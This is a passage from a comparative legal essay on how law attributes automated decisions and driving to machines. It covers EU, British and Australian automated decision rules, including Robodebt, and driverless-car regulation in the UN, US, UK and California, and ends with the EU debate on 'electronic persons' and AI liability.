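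The larger change is in when automated decisions are allowed. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a permissive system with safeguards. An insurer, for example, no longer has to show that an automated refusal is necessary for a contract, but it must tell the customer about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The stricter rules still apply to special categories of data, such as health and religion, according to the National Law Review. According to the British government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, police forces can postpone the safeguards for limited reasons such as national security if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

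According to the law firm Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to encourage innovation and efficiency. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The data protection regulator began consulting on guidance about them on 31 March. Customers keep most of the rights Article 22 gave them after a decision, but organisations no longer have to justify in advance using a program alone. That requirement protected people who never complain, who are probably the majority.

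The European Commission proposed a smaller loosening in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. Under the authorities' reading, an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if an equally effective and less intrusive method exists. Under the proposal, the contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision. A bank could then use a program to refuse loan applications even if it had enough staff to assess them.

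In the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, a first compromise text appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi credits criticism from campaigners, academics and data protection authorities for this and other retreats. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and addresses AI training and cookies. The article lists no change to automated decisions. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position, and that it still had none on 25 October. Article 22 therefore still applies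 as the Court interpreted it in 2023.

### A computer's decision as the Secretary's

Australian legislators started from a different problem. When a statute gives a power to the head of a department, only that person or someone acting under proper authority can use it, and the power can't be delegated to a computer program. If a program rejected a pension claim with no official involved, a court might find that nobody with the power to reject the claim had done so.

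Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the Secretary of the department to arrange for computer programs under the Secretary's control to make any decision that the Secretary could make under social security law. Such a decision "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Family assistance and migration law contain similar provisions.

The Australian section resembles Britain's rule for works with no human author. Each parliament openly accepted that a machine could do something the law had reserved for people, then treated a person as having done it. The Australian version works better because it names one officeholder, the Secretary, so nobody has to work out who made "the arrangements necessary", as under the British rule. It describes the program as making decisions but attributes every result to the Secretary. It does not require anyone to tell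 claimants that a program decided their case, or limit the kinds of decision a program may make.

The Administrative Review Council, which then advised the Australian government on administrative law, tried to supply such a limit. Its 2004 report, *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*, distinguished systems that help an official decide from systems that make the decision themselves. It advised that the second kind was generally suitable only for decisions without discretion. A program can check whether a claimant is over 67, but it should not judge whether she had a "reasonable excuse" for missing an appointment. The Council also wanted legislation to authorise automated decisions expressly, and systems to record how they reached each result. Its advice took the form of 27 principles of good practice, which agencies did not have to follow.

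### Does a decision need a mind?

Section 6A covers only social security. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court considered a tax dispute to which no similar provision applied. Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest on it. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter saying it would accept about $839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid on time, but the office later demanded more interest and said it had never decided to waive any. An officer had entered details into a template and a computer had produced the letter, but the officer had not considered whether to waive the interest.

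Two of the three judges ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was the outward expression, but there was no conclusion behind it, so the office had made no binding decision. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal concept of a decision had to change as technology allowed decisions to be made partly or wholly without human mental input. He also worried that people could no longer rely on official letters if an agency could later disown them by pointing to what its officer had been thinking.

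Kerr's view is more convincing for the person who gets the letter, who can't know what the officer was thinking. The majority also has a point, because an agency should not lose public money whenever a template contains the wrong sentence. But the same law would usually hold a company to such a letter. The drafters of the American contract rules of 1999 found the necessary intention in the programming and use of the machine, and Air Canada had to compensate a customer for what its chatbot told him.

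The European and Australian courts used different tests for whether a decision had been made. In *OQ* the judges looked at the effect on the person and held that a score was a decision even though no human had considered it. In *Pintarich* they looked for a mental process and held that a signed letter was not a decision. The people involved also had different aims, since a European who establishes that there was a decision gains rights against it, while Pintarich wanted to hold the tax office to one. Still, *Pintarich* makes the deeming rules much more important, because if an agency lets a program decide without such a rule, the result may have no legal effect as a decision.

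### Robodebt

The Australian government's largest experiment with automated decisions checked the incomes of social security recipients and did not use artificial intelligence. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, and the tax office had their income for the year. The social security department had long compared the two and had staff investigate discrepancies, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under the scheme, which began in 2015 and became largely automated in 2016, recipients had to explain discrepancies themselves. If they did not, or could not find old payslips, the system divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

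Suppose Nadia earned $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, lost her job, and claimed unemployment benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no income for those 13 fortnights. Her income for the Australian tax year, which runs from July to June, was $26,000. The system spread this over 26 fortnights and counted her as earning $1,000 in each, including those when she was on benefit. She then got a demand to repay most of her benefit. This method gave correct results for people with steady incomes all year, but they were the least likely to need unemployment benefit for part of it.

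The automated system could start about 20,000 such reviews a week, as many as officials had previously started in a year. The government claimed about $1.76 billion in invalid debts from some 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was not valid, and in 2020 it began to repay the money. It settled a class action in 2021 for a further $112 million and agreed in September 2025 to pay another $475 million.

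A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The responsible department's lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. The government never sought one, and the Cabinet approved the scheme without learning of the advice. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

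The deeming rule did not cause Robodebt, and it could not have made the debts lawful. Section 6A treats a program's decision as the Secretary's, but the Secretary had no power to demand money on the basis of an average, whether in person or through a program. Automation increased the scale of the demands and made it less likely that someone would notice a mistake. An investigator who telephoned Nadia's employer would have learned that she left in December.

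The right of review did not stop the system either. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard social security appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against his rulings. An appeal would have risked setting a precedent. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them. The system ran for more than two and a half years after his first ruling.

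Holmes recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. She also recommended a body with power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, and consulted on a general framework from November 2024 to January 2025. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and the same reform revived the Administrative Review Council, which had stopped work in 2015. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if they use programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Australia, like Canada, has issued rules for AI agents in government.

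The 2004 warning about discretion still applied in August 2025, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that an automated system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the system kept cancelling them without any official doing this.

### One wrong refusal under three sets of rules

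Suppose Nadia now applies for a benefit, and a program refuses her because it has averaged her income in the same way, without any employee looking at the claim. Her legal position depends on where she lives.

| | European Union | Britain since February 2026 | Australian social security |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a program refuse her by itself? | In practice, only if a law authorises it and provides safeguards | Generally yes, with safeguards | Yes, under the Secretary's control |
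| Must the office tell her that a program decided? | Yes | Yes | Section 6A does not require it |
| What can she demand because a program decided? | Human intervention, a chance to give her side and contest the refusal, and information about the logic | Human intervention and a chance to make representations and contest the refusal | Nothing extra |
| Who answers for the refusal? | The office | The office | The Secretary |

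The Australian column, which looks worst, leaves out the remedy most likely to get Nadia her money. Because the refusal counts as the Secretary's decision, she can ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal, which considers the claim afresh and can replace the decision with its own. European countries and Britain also have benefit appeals, so Article 22 and its British successor add to ordinary remedies. They help mainly at the start, when someone who learns that a program refused her, and on what logic, can see that it averaged her income. An Australian who gets only a figure and a deadline may assume that the office is right.

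European law could also have applied to the averaging itself. In *OQ* the Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to minimise the risk of error. A method that assigns false income to anyone with irregular work would be hard to defend under that standard. A data protection authority could order the office to stop using it for everyone, which an individual appeal does not do. But the authority would have to find out about the method and act, and in *OQ* the Hesse commissioner had sided with SCHUFA.

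The European protection has a gap that the Australian one does not. If a clerk examines Nadia's refusal carefully enough for his involvement to count as meaningful, but trusts the averaged figure, she loses her rights under Article 22 even though the refusal is just as wrong. Dutch tax officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, using a risk model to pick files that employees then examined. In Australia, Nadia has the same right to review whether a clerk, a program or both refused her, and she does not have to prove which it was. At an Australian agency with no deeming rule, though, she might first have to persuade a court that anyone had decided her claim.

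## Road traffic law and the question of who is driving, 1968 to 2026

Until recently, a car needed somebody inside to steer it, and traffic law was written on that assumption. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which a United Nations conference drew up in the autumn of 1968, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. It defines a driver as any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals along a road, and it requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals at all times.

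### A requirement "deemed to be satisfied"

By the 2000s some cars could brake or keep to their lane on their own, and it was no longer clear that the driver controlled them at all times. An amendment in force since March 2016 treats such systems as compatible with the driver's duty to control the car if they meet international rules on vehicle construction, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. Because the car still needs a driver, the amendment continued to treat these systems as tools.

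In 2020 eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, proposed to go further. The United Nations (2020) circulated their text, whose stated purpose was legal certainty. The resulting Article 34 bis entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch government's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021). The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021) gives the full wording. The requirement to have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on operating such vehicles. The system must do all the driving, including watching the road, reacting to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres.

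Article 34 bis is a deeming rule, but it does less than the Australian one for social security decisions, which makes an official responsible for the result. It only removes an objection to driverless cars, and does not make the system a driver or transfer the driver's duties to anyone. Each country has to settle those matters in its own law. The article also applies only in countries whose rules allow the system, so a car could satisfy the Convention's requirement for a driver in one country and fail it after crossing the border.

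International standards for the vehicles took longer. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires manufacturers to make a safety case for their systems.

### Google's letter

The United States never joined the Vienna Convention. Its states license drivers and write the traffic rules, while the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles. Those standards were also written for human drivers, and defined the driver as the occupant seated "immediately behind the steering control system".

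Google was developing a car with no steering wheel or pedals because it feared that people inside might interfere with the software's decisions. In November 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran the project, asked NHTSA how such a car could meet the standards. He suggested that NHTSA could decide that "driver" had no meaning for this car and that the provisions mentioning one did not apply, interpret "driver" as the self-driving system, or treat whoever sat in the left front seat as being in the driver's position.

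NHTSA (2016) answered after twelve weeks, in a letter of 4 February 2016, and chose the second reading. Nobody inside the car could drive it, so the agency took the driver to be "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". This is a clear example of the decision-maker framing, since the machine performs the act that the rules are about. But the agency also described the system as "an item of motor vehicle equipment", so it treated the same object as both the driver and a part of the car.

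Headlines mostly left out the letter's limits. It interpreted existing rules, it applied only to the design Google had described, and the agency could change or revoke it. It did not decide who would pay for a crash. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the reading significant but said "the burden remains on self-driving car manufacturers" to prove that their vehicles met the standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016). *Google Self-Driving Cars Are Legal Drivers, U.S. Rules* (Crowe, 2016) contrasted the letter with a proposal California regulators had made two months earlier to require a licensed human in every self-driving car.

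### Why the brake pedal needed a new rule

Calling the system a driver did not by itself mean that the car met the standard on brakes. Google maintained that its car would pass the standard's stopping tests, which measure whether a car can stop within a set distance. But the standard also requires that service brakes, the ones that slow a moving car, "shall be activated by means of a foot control".

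NHTSA's lawyers agreed that the system could count as the driver under this standard. That did not help Google, because the standard's wording also required the use of a foot. The system had no feet and the car had no pedal, so its ability to brake electronically did not meet the requirement. An agency can clarify its rules by interpretation, but it cannot adopt a reading that contradicts their wording, so NHTSA would have to amend the standard. In the meantime, Google could apply for an exemption by showing that its car was equally safe.

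Another standard requires that the service brake "be depressed" before a car can shift out of park. Because that wording does not mention a foot, the lawyers accepted that software could in theory satisfy it, though they wanted to know more about how the system applied the brake.

In other cases a standard's wording could apply to the software, but NHTSA had no way to check compliance. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA then tests some of them. The rear-visibility standard requires that the driver have a certain view behind the car, and NHTSA agreed that the software could receive this view instead. But the test depends on the position of the driver's eyes, which software doesn't have, and nobody had worked out how to tell whether sensors cover as much as a person can see with mirrors. NHTSA therefore declined to treat the car as compliant until it had written such a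 test.

The agency sometimes doubted that a requirement still had a purpose. Its lawyers wondered, for example, whether a car that nobody inside can drive needs windscreen wipers. Only a few questions were easy, such as where to put the "driver's side" tyre-pressure label. Google could attach it on the left, where it had always been.

### What NHTSA did with the word "driver"

NHTSA wrote in 2016 that it would consider updating its definition of a driver. In October 2018 its parent agency, the Department of Transportation, published *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, its third set of guidance on automated vehicles. The department stated there that it would interpret and adapt the terms "driver" and "operator" to include automated systems. The policy was not limited to one company's car, but as guidance it did not change any regulation.

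NHTSA deliberately left its definition of "driver" unchanged when it amended its standards in *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), a final rule on how cars protect people in a crash. Officials explained that the term appears throughout the standards, including many that this rule did not cover and whose implications the agency had not yet studied. The crash rules also did not need a new definition, and officials thought they would be better able to write one if they ever defined automated driving systems.

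NHTSA's 2022 occupant safety rule for automated vehicles redefined the driver's seat as a seat with immediate access to manual driving controls. In a car without such controls, the left front seat is a passenger seat and must protect its occupant as well as the right front seat does. Vehicles that carry only goods need not meet the occupant protection requirements. Outside the rule, officials spoke more freely of the machine as a driver. Roads & Bridges' *NHTSA finalizes occupant safety rule for automated vehicles* (2022) quotes Steven Cliff, the agency's deputy head, on what must happen "as the driver changes from a person to a machine".

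On 26 June 2026, more than ten years after the letter, NHTSA proposed the amendment that Google's brakes needed. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the foot pedal would remain compulsory only in vehicles with manual controls. Required stopping distances would stay the same, but in a car without a pedal they would be measured from the moment the system sends the electronic command to brake. The brake warning light, which must now be visible to the driver, would have to be visible from every seat. In March, NHTSA had already proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from the standards on windscreen wipers and defrosters and, in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), from displaying the selected gear.

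These proposals come close to the reading that the agency passed over in 2016, under which requirements written for a human driver don't apply. The test is now whether a car has controls that a person could use, which an inspector can see by looking inside. It avoids the question of whether software is a driver. This is probably better drafting, since the word "driver" never helped in applying the brake requirements.

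These standards do not cover how well the software drives, so a car can meet every braking standard and still fail to brake at a red light. When NHTSA proposed its crash rule in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, objected that the proposal opened a path for self-driving cars without ground rules for their behaviour. The agency replied in the final rule of 2022 that the path already existed, because its standards did not prevent companies from adding self-driving software to a car with ordinary controls. For the same reason, the delay over the pedal did not stop robotaxis. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, put its software into ordinary Jaguars, which have wheels and pedals that passengers are not meant to touch. In *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA announced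 that it was separately developing performance requirements for real driving.

Until those exist, it treats bad driving as a product defect. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed motorway lanes and had not stayed stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A human driver who ignores an officer gets a ticket, and other people who drive the same model are unaffected. Waymo's cars share their software, so all of them may make the same mistake, and a recall suits that better than a ticket.

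### Britain names a company

The UK government (2021) told Parliament that Article 34 bis required no new domestic legislation. The treaty indeed required none, but Britain still had no rule on who would be legally responsible for a self-driving car. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission had been working on one since 2018, and Parliament adopted most of their scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

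Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. The government must authorise such a vehicle before a company can put it on the road as self-driving, and ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. Every authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act does not make the machine itself a driver. If the vehicle does something that would be a traffic offence with a person in control, the Act calls it a traffic infraction, and the regulator can order the company to correct the problem, make it compensate people, or fine it. A company that withholds safety information, or gives false safety information, commits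 a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies as a result.

The Act also protects the person in the driver's seat, whom it calls the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. She must still be fit to drive, must take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so, and is responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. A vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to oversee the journey.

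Without this protection, she would still have been the driver in law and could unfairly have lost her licence for an error she had been told she need not watch for. The weak point is the handover. A person who has been reading for an hour may need a long time to understand the road ahead, but she becomes liable for the driving again when the time allowed for taking over runs out. The government planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027, with pilot taxi and bus services before then.

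### California's notices

California had a rule for who counts as the operator of an autonomous vehicle long before it could punish anyone for the vehicle's driving. Under the rule, which appears in *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A company can be that person. But the definition applies only to the part of the state's vehicle code about autonomous vehicles, and police write tickets for bad driving under other parts, which assume a human driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket.

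Parking tickets posed no problem because they go to the vehicle's owner. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports city figures showing that Waymo paid $957,008 for 8,309 San Francisco parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, or about $115 each, but the company paid nothing for running a red light. Texas had closed this gap in 2017 by making the owner of an automated driving system its operator under traffic law, so California's problem came from its statute, not from the technology.

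Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explains the procedure. The officer may speak to the company's remote operator and leave the notice in the car with the registration papers. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's driving endangered someone. A company that doesn't send it can lose its permit.

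The notice is closer to a complaint to a licensing body than to a ticket. It carries no fine. Under the State of California's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, it also creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company can contest it. According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV investigates each notice and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company can't fix the problem. Many accounts still call the notice a ticket, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says police can "cite" companies.

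For a company with thousands of cars, a driving ban is a far greater threat than a fine. In November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its vehicles an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It did so because Waymo's taxis had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

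### A taxi runs a red light

Suppose a police officer sees a driverless taxi run a red light and break a cyclist's leg while the taxi's only passenger is asleep in the back.

| | California | Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the driver? | No person in the car; the taxi company is the "operator" | Nobody |
| Who is fined for the red light? | Nobody; the company gets a notice and its permit is at risk | The self-driving entity, if the regulator decides on a fine |
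| Who pays the cyclist? | The company, if she shows negligence or a defective product | The car's insurer, without proof of fault |

Owen is a passenger in both places and owes nothing. The cyclist is better off in Britain because, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for harm an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. She doesn't have to find out why the car missed the light, and the insurer may then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the software developer. In California she may have to find out, which could mean hiring experts to examine the company's software, though the company would have good reasons to settle a case this clear. California requires the company to have $5 million in insurance, a bond, or proof that it can cover that sum itself.

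In a country that had added only Article 34 bis to its older national law, the taxi would be lawful, and both the fine and the damages would depend on that older law. It may be enough for damages. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a vehicle has long had to pay for most injuries it causes, whether or not the driver was at fault. Fines are harder, because traffic offences usually require somebody to have driven badly.

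The answers change if Owen owns the car and sits behind the wheel while it drives itself. In Britain he is the user-in-charge and cannot be prosecuted for the red light unless he ignored a proper demand to take over. In California he counts as the operator because he is in the driver's seat, even if the software made every decision. It is unclear how far that would protect him from an ordinary ticket or expose him to one.

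### Why a machine could take the wheel

Thaler's applications failed because ownership starts with the inventor or author, and a machine can't own anything. A driver has duties to the people nearby but gains no right of ownership, so if a machine drives, somebody else can bear those duties without leaving a gap in a chain of title. NHTSA could therefore call software a driver in 2016 without granting it any rights.

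Refusing to accept a machine as the driver would also have had greater consequences. An applicant whose machine is refused as an inventor can often name himself instead. If the law requires a human driver, a company with an empty car has nobody to name. Officials could have made a remote supervisor the driver, but someone who watches many cars at once does not control any of them in the way traffic law requires. So the choice was between accepting the machine and banning it, and carmakers, technology companies and several governments were asking for it to be accepted. In copyright, writers and artists were asking for machines to be refused.

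It also helps that officials can test driving. They can measure stopping distances and count crashes per mile whether a person or a computer is in control, whereas originality and conception depend on where a work or an idea came from.

Road traffic law and copyright differ less than the word "driver" suggests. NHTSA has not changed its definition, Article 34 bis treats a requirement as met without naming a driver, and the British Act makes a company responsible for a car that nobody drives. Copyright officials accept that software can produce a picture and object only to anyone owning it. In both fields, the description of the machine changed more than the rule that a person or company must be responsible for it. Road law had to identify one so that injured people could be compensated, but a picture can go without an owner without harming its viewers.

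## The European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons, 2017 to 2026

British and Californian legislators chose to make companies and their insurers pay an injured cyclist. In 2017 the European Parliament raised a stranger possibility, that the machine itself might pay, and asked the European Commission to study whether the most autonomous robots should become "electronic persons". No official body has moved further from treating computers as tools, but the Parliament gave up the idea less than four years later.

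### How a company is a person

Companies are legal persons, so they can owe debts that their owners do not. In 1892 Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he owned 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make Salomon pay its debts. In 1896 the House of Lords held that the company was a separate person, so Salomon did not have to pay.

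The law made companies separate holders of assets and debts so that traders could risk a fixed sum in a business and keep their houses if it failed, not because anyone thought a company had a mind. Legislators also choose which rights a legal person gets. A company can own property, sign contracts and go to court, but it can't vote or marry. Legislators could therefore make a robot a legal person without giving it human rights. An injured person could then sue the robot, and any compensation would come from whatever money the robot had.

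### What the Parliament asked for

In 2015 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots, which produced a draft in May 2016. The Parliament adopted the final text, a resolution titled *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017 by more than three votes to one. The resolution is not a law. Only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation, though the Parliament can ask it to.

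In one recital, members wrote that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be considered "simple tools in the hands of other actors", such as the manufacturer, owner or user. They defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence. They asked the Commission to consider several ways of compensating victims. Most were already used for cars, such as compulsory insurance and a fund for uninsured harm. The last was a specific legal status "in the long run", so that at least the most sophisticated robots could be electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

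The resolution was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Members also wrote that, at least for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". They changed the official description of the machine, much as the Office of Technology Assessment had in 1986, but did not change any attribution rule. Their definition of a smart robot also required a physical body, which would exclude most AI agents of 2026.

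### The argument from a gap in liability

The case for a new status rested on a gap in the law of compensation. Put in order, the recitals argue as follows:

1. A robot cannot be liable under existing law, so a victim has to find a person or company to sue.
2. Ordinary fault rules reach someone only if the harm traces back to that person, who could have foreseen and avoided it.
3. A robot that learns from its own experience may behave in ways that nobody could foresee.
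4. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products makes manufacturers pay without fault, but the victim must prove the defect and its link to the harm, and learned behaviour may not be a defect.
5. Existing rules will therefore sometimes fail to identify anyone who has to pay.

The Law Commission's example of a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover fits this argument well. But members overstated the fourth point when they wrote that the 1985 directive covers only manufacturing defects. It covers any product that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, including a badly designed one. Members also conceded that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. If a legislature imposes strict liability on one of them, that party is liable even if nobody foresaw the harm.

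Even if the whole argument is right, it shows only that victims need somebody to compensate them. The case for electronic persons must also show that a robot would be a better payer than its maker or owner, and the resolution does not argue this.

### The opposition

In October 2016, before members voted, the Parliament published *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for its legal affairs committee that advised against legal personality for robots. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote the study.

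The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, opposed the idea in *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion of 31 May, within four months of the vote. In a later summary of its views, the EESC (2019) argued that legal personality would make liability law less effective at preventing harm and create a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else pays for the damage. A manufacturer that knows a robot's own fund will pay for accidents has less reason to test the robot. The objection is serious, but it applies to any limit on liability, including the one that protected Salomon.

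In March 2018 Nevejans wrote an open letter to the Commission, which was then preparing its AI strategy. More than 150 experts had signed by April, according to Euronews (2018). They called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and thought the Parliament's view of robots owed too much to science fiction and sensational press reports. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), by a signatory at Utrecht University, sets out the legal objections. The signatories denied that it was impossible to hold people liable for self-learning robots. They also argued that a status modelled on human beings would bring rights that conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights, and that the company model did not fit either, because people direct a company.

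The objection about rights is the weakest of these, because the law need not model an electronic person on a human being. The point about companies is stronger. If someone sues a company, its directors hire a lawyer and decide whether to settle. A robot would need somebody to do this for it, probably its owner or maker, whom the victim could have sued in the first place.

The Utrecht signatory added that it is hard to say which machines take decisions, because one could argue that even the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch squares on a grid on and off, does so. A law that made some robots persons would have to make this distinction, and lawyers would then argue over it in every large claim.

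The Commission did not take up the Parliament's idea in its strategy of April 2018. Instead it appointed a group of outside experts on liability. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for liability purposes.

The experts conceded that legal personality could consist of duties alone, so they based their objection on money rather than rights. If a driverless car were liable for its own accidents, someone would have to insure it or give it assets, or its victims would get nothing. If its assets ran out, victims would seek compensation from the people who profited from it, as creditors sometimes do with companies, and courts would have to decide when to pierce "the electronic veil". If the car had enough to pay everyone in full,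 its personality would be "a mere formality".

This is the best argument made against the proposal. It shows that legal personality would not by itself bring victims any more money. Personality could still be useful, because even a formality can save a victim from having to find out which of five companies to sue. The experts proposed to solve that problem instead by making one person, the operator who controls the risk and benefits from the machine, strictly liable for risky technology in public places. If two parties qualified, such as a car's owner and the company that constantly updates its software, the one with more control would pay. For other uses, they proposed that a business that replaced an employee with an autonomous system should be liable for the system as it would have been for the employee.

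### The Parliament changes its mind

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Members now considered it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality, reasoning that the harm such systems cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The same day they adopted a resolution on intellectual property that also rejected legal personality for AI, as Lexgo, a Belgian legal news site, noted.

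The 2020 resolution included a complete draft regulation, which clarified that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury, and would have to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would have to pay unless they proved they had chosen, monitored and updated the system with due care. The distinction between the operator who uses a system and the one who runs it in the background came from the expert group, so the group's report very probably influenced the change. A new Parliament had also taken office in 2019.

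Members did not go back to calling AI a simple tool. They still described some systems as autonomous and opaque, and accepted that it might be impossible to trace a harmful act to any human decision. But in 2017 they had treated a robot's autonomy as a reason to consider making the robot itself answerable, whereas the 2020 draft barred operators from escaping liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. The change took three years and eight months. Members changed their position because they had found another way to get victims paid, not because of any new machine, since learning systems had only become more capable in the meantime.

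Their draft would not have helped every victim, though. A household robot would probably not have counted as high-risk, so its operators could have avoided paying by proving due care. If the maker had tested and updated the robot properly, the infant's family might still have received nothing.

### Two directives, of which one became law

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives instead of the Parliament's regulation. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, was much more modest than the Parliament's draft. It would have kept fault-based claims and made them easier to prove. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence, and under certain conditions would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the harm.

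Governments and members of the Parliament were unenthusiastic. The Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's page tracking the file. On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Euronews (2025) quoted its promise to assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach. The announcement came just after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticized European AI rules at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have played a part, but notes that the proposal was already in trouble. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

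The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024. It replaces the 1985 directive for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. As the law firm Arthur Cox notes, it covers software, including AI. It also deals directly with several of the complaints of 2017:

| Complaint in the 2017 resolution | Rule in the new directive |
|---|---|
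| Robots change as they learn | Courts must take a product's ability to keep learning into account when they decide whether it is defective |
| The victim must prove the defect and its link to the harm | Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult |
| Nobody may have foreseen the harm | The maker's fault is irrelevant |

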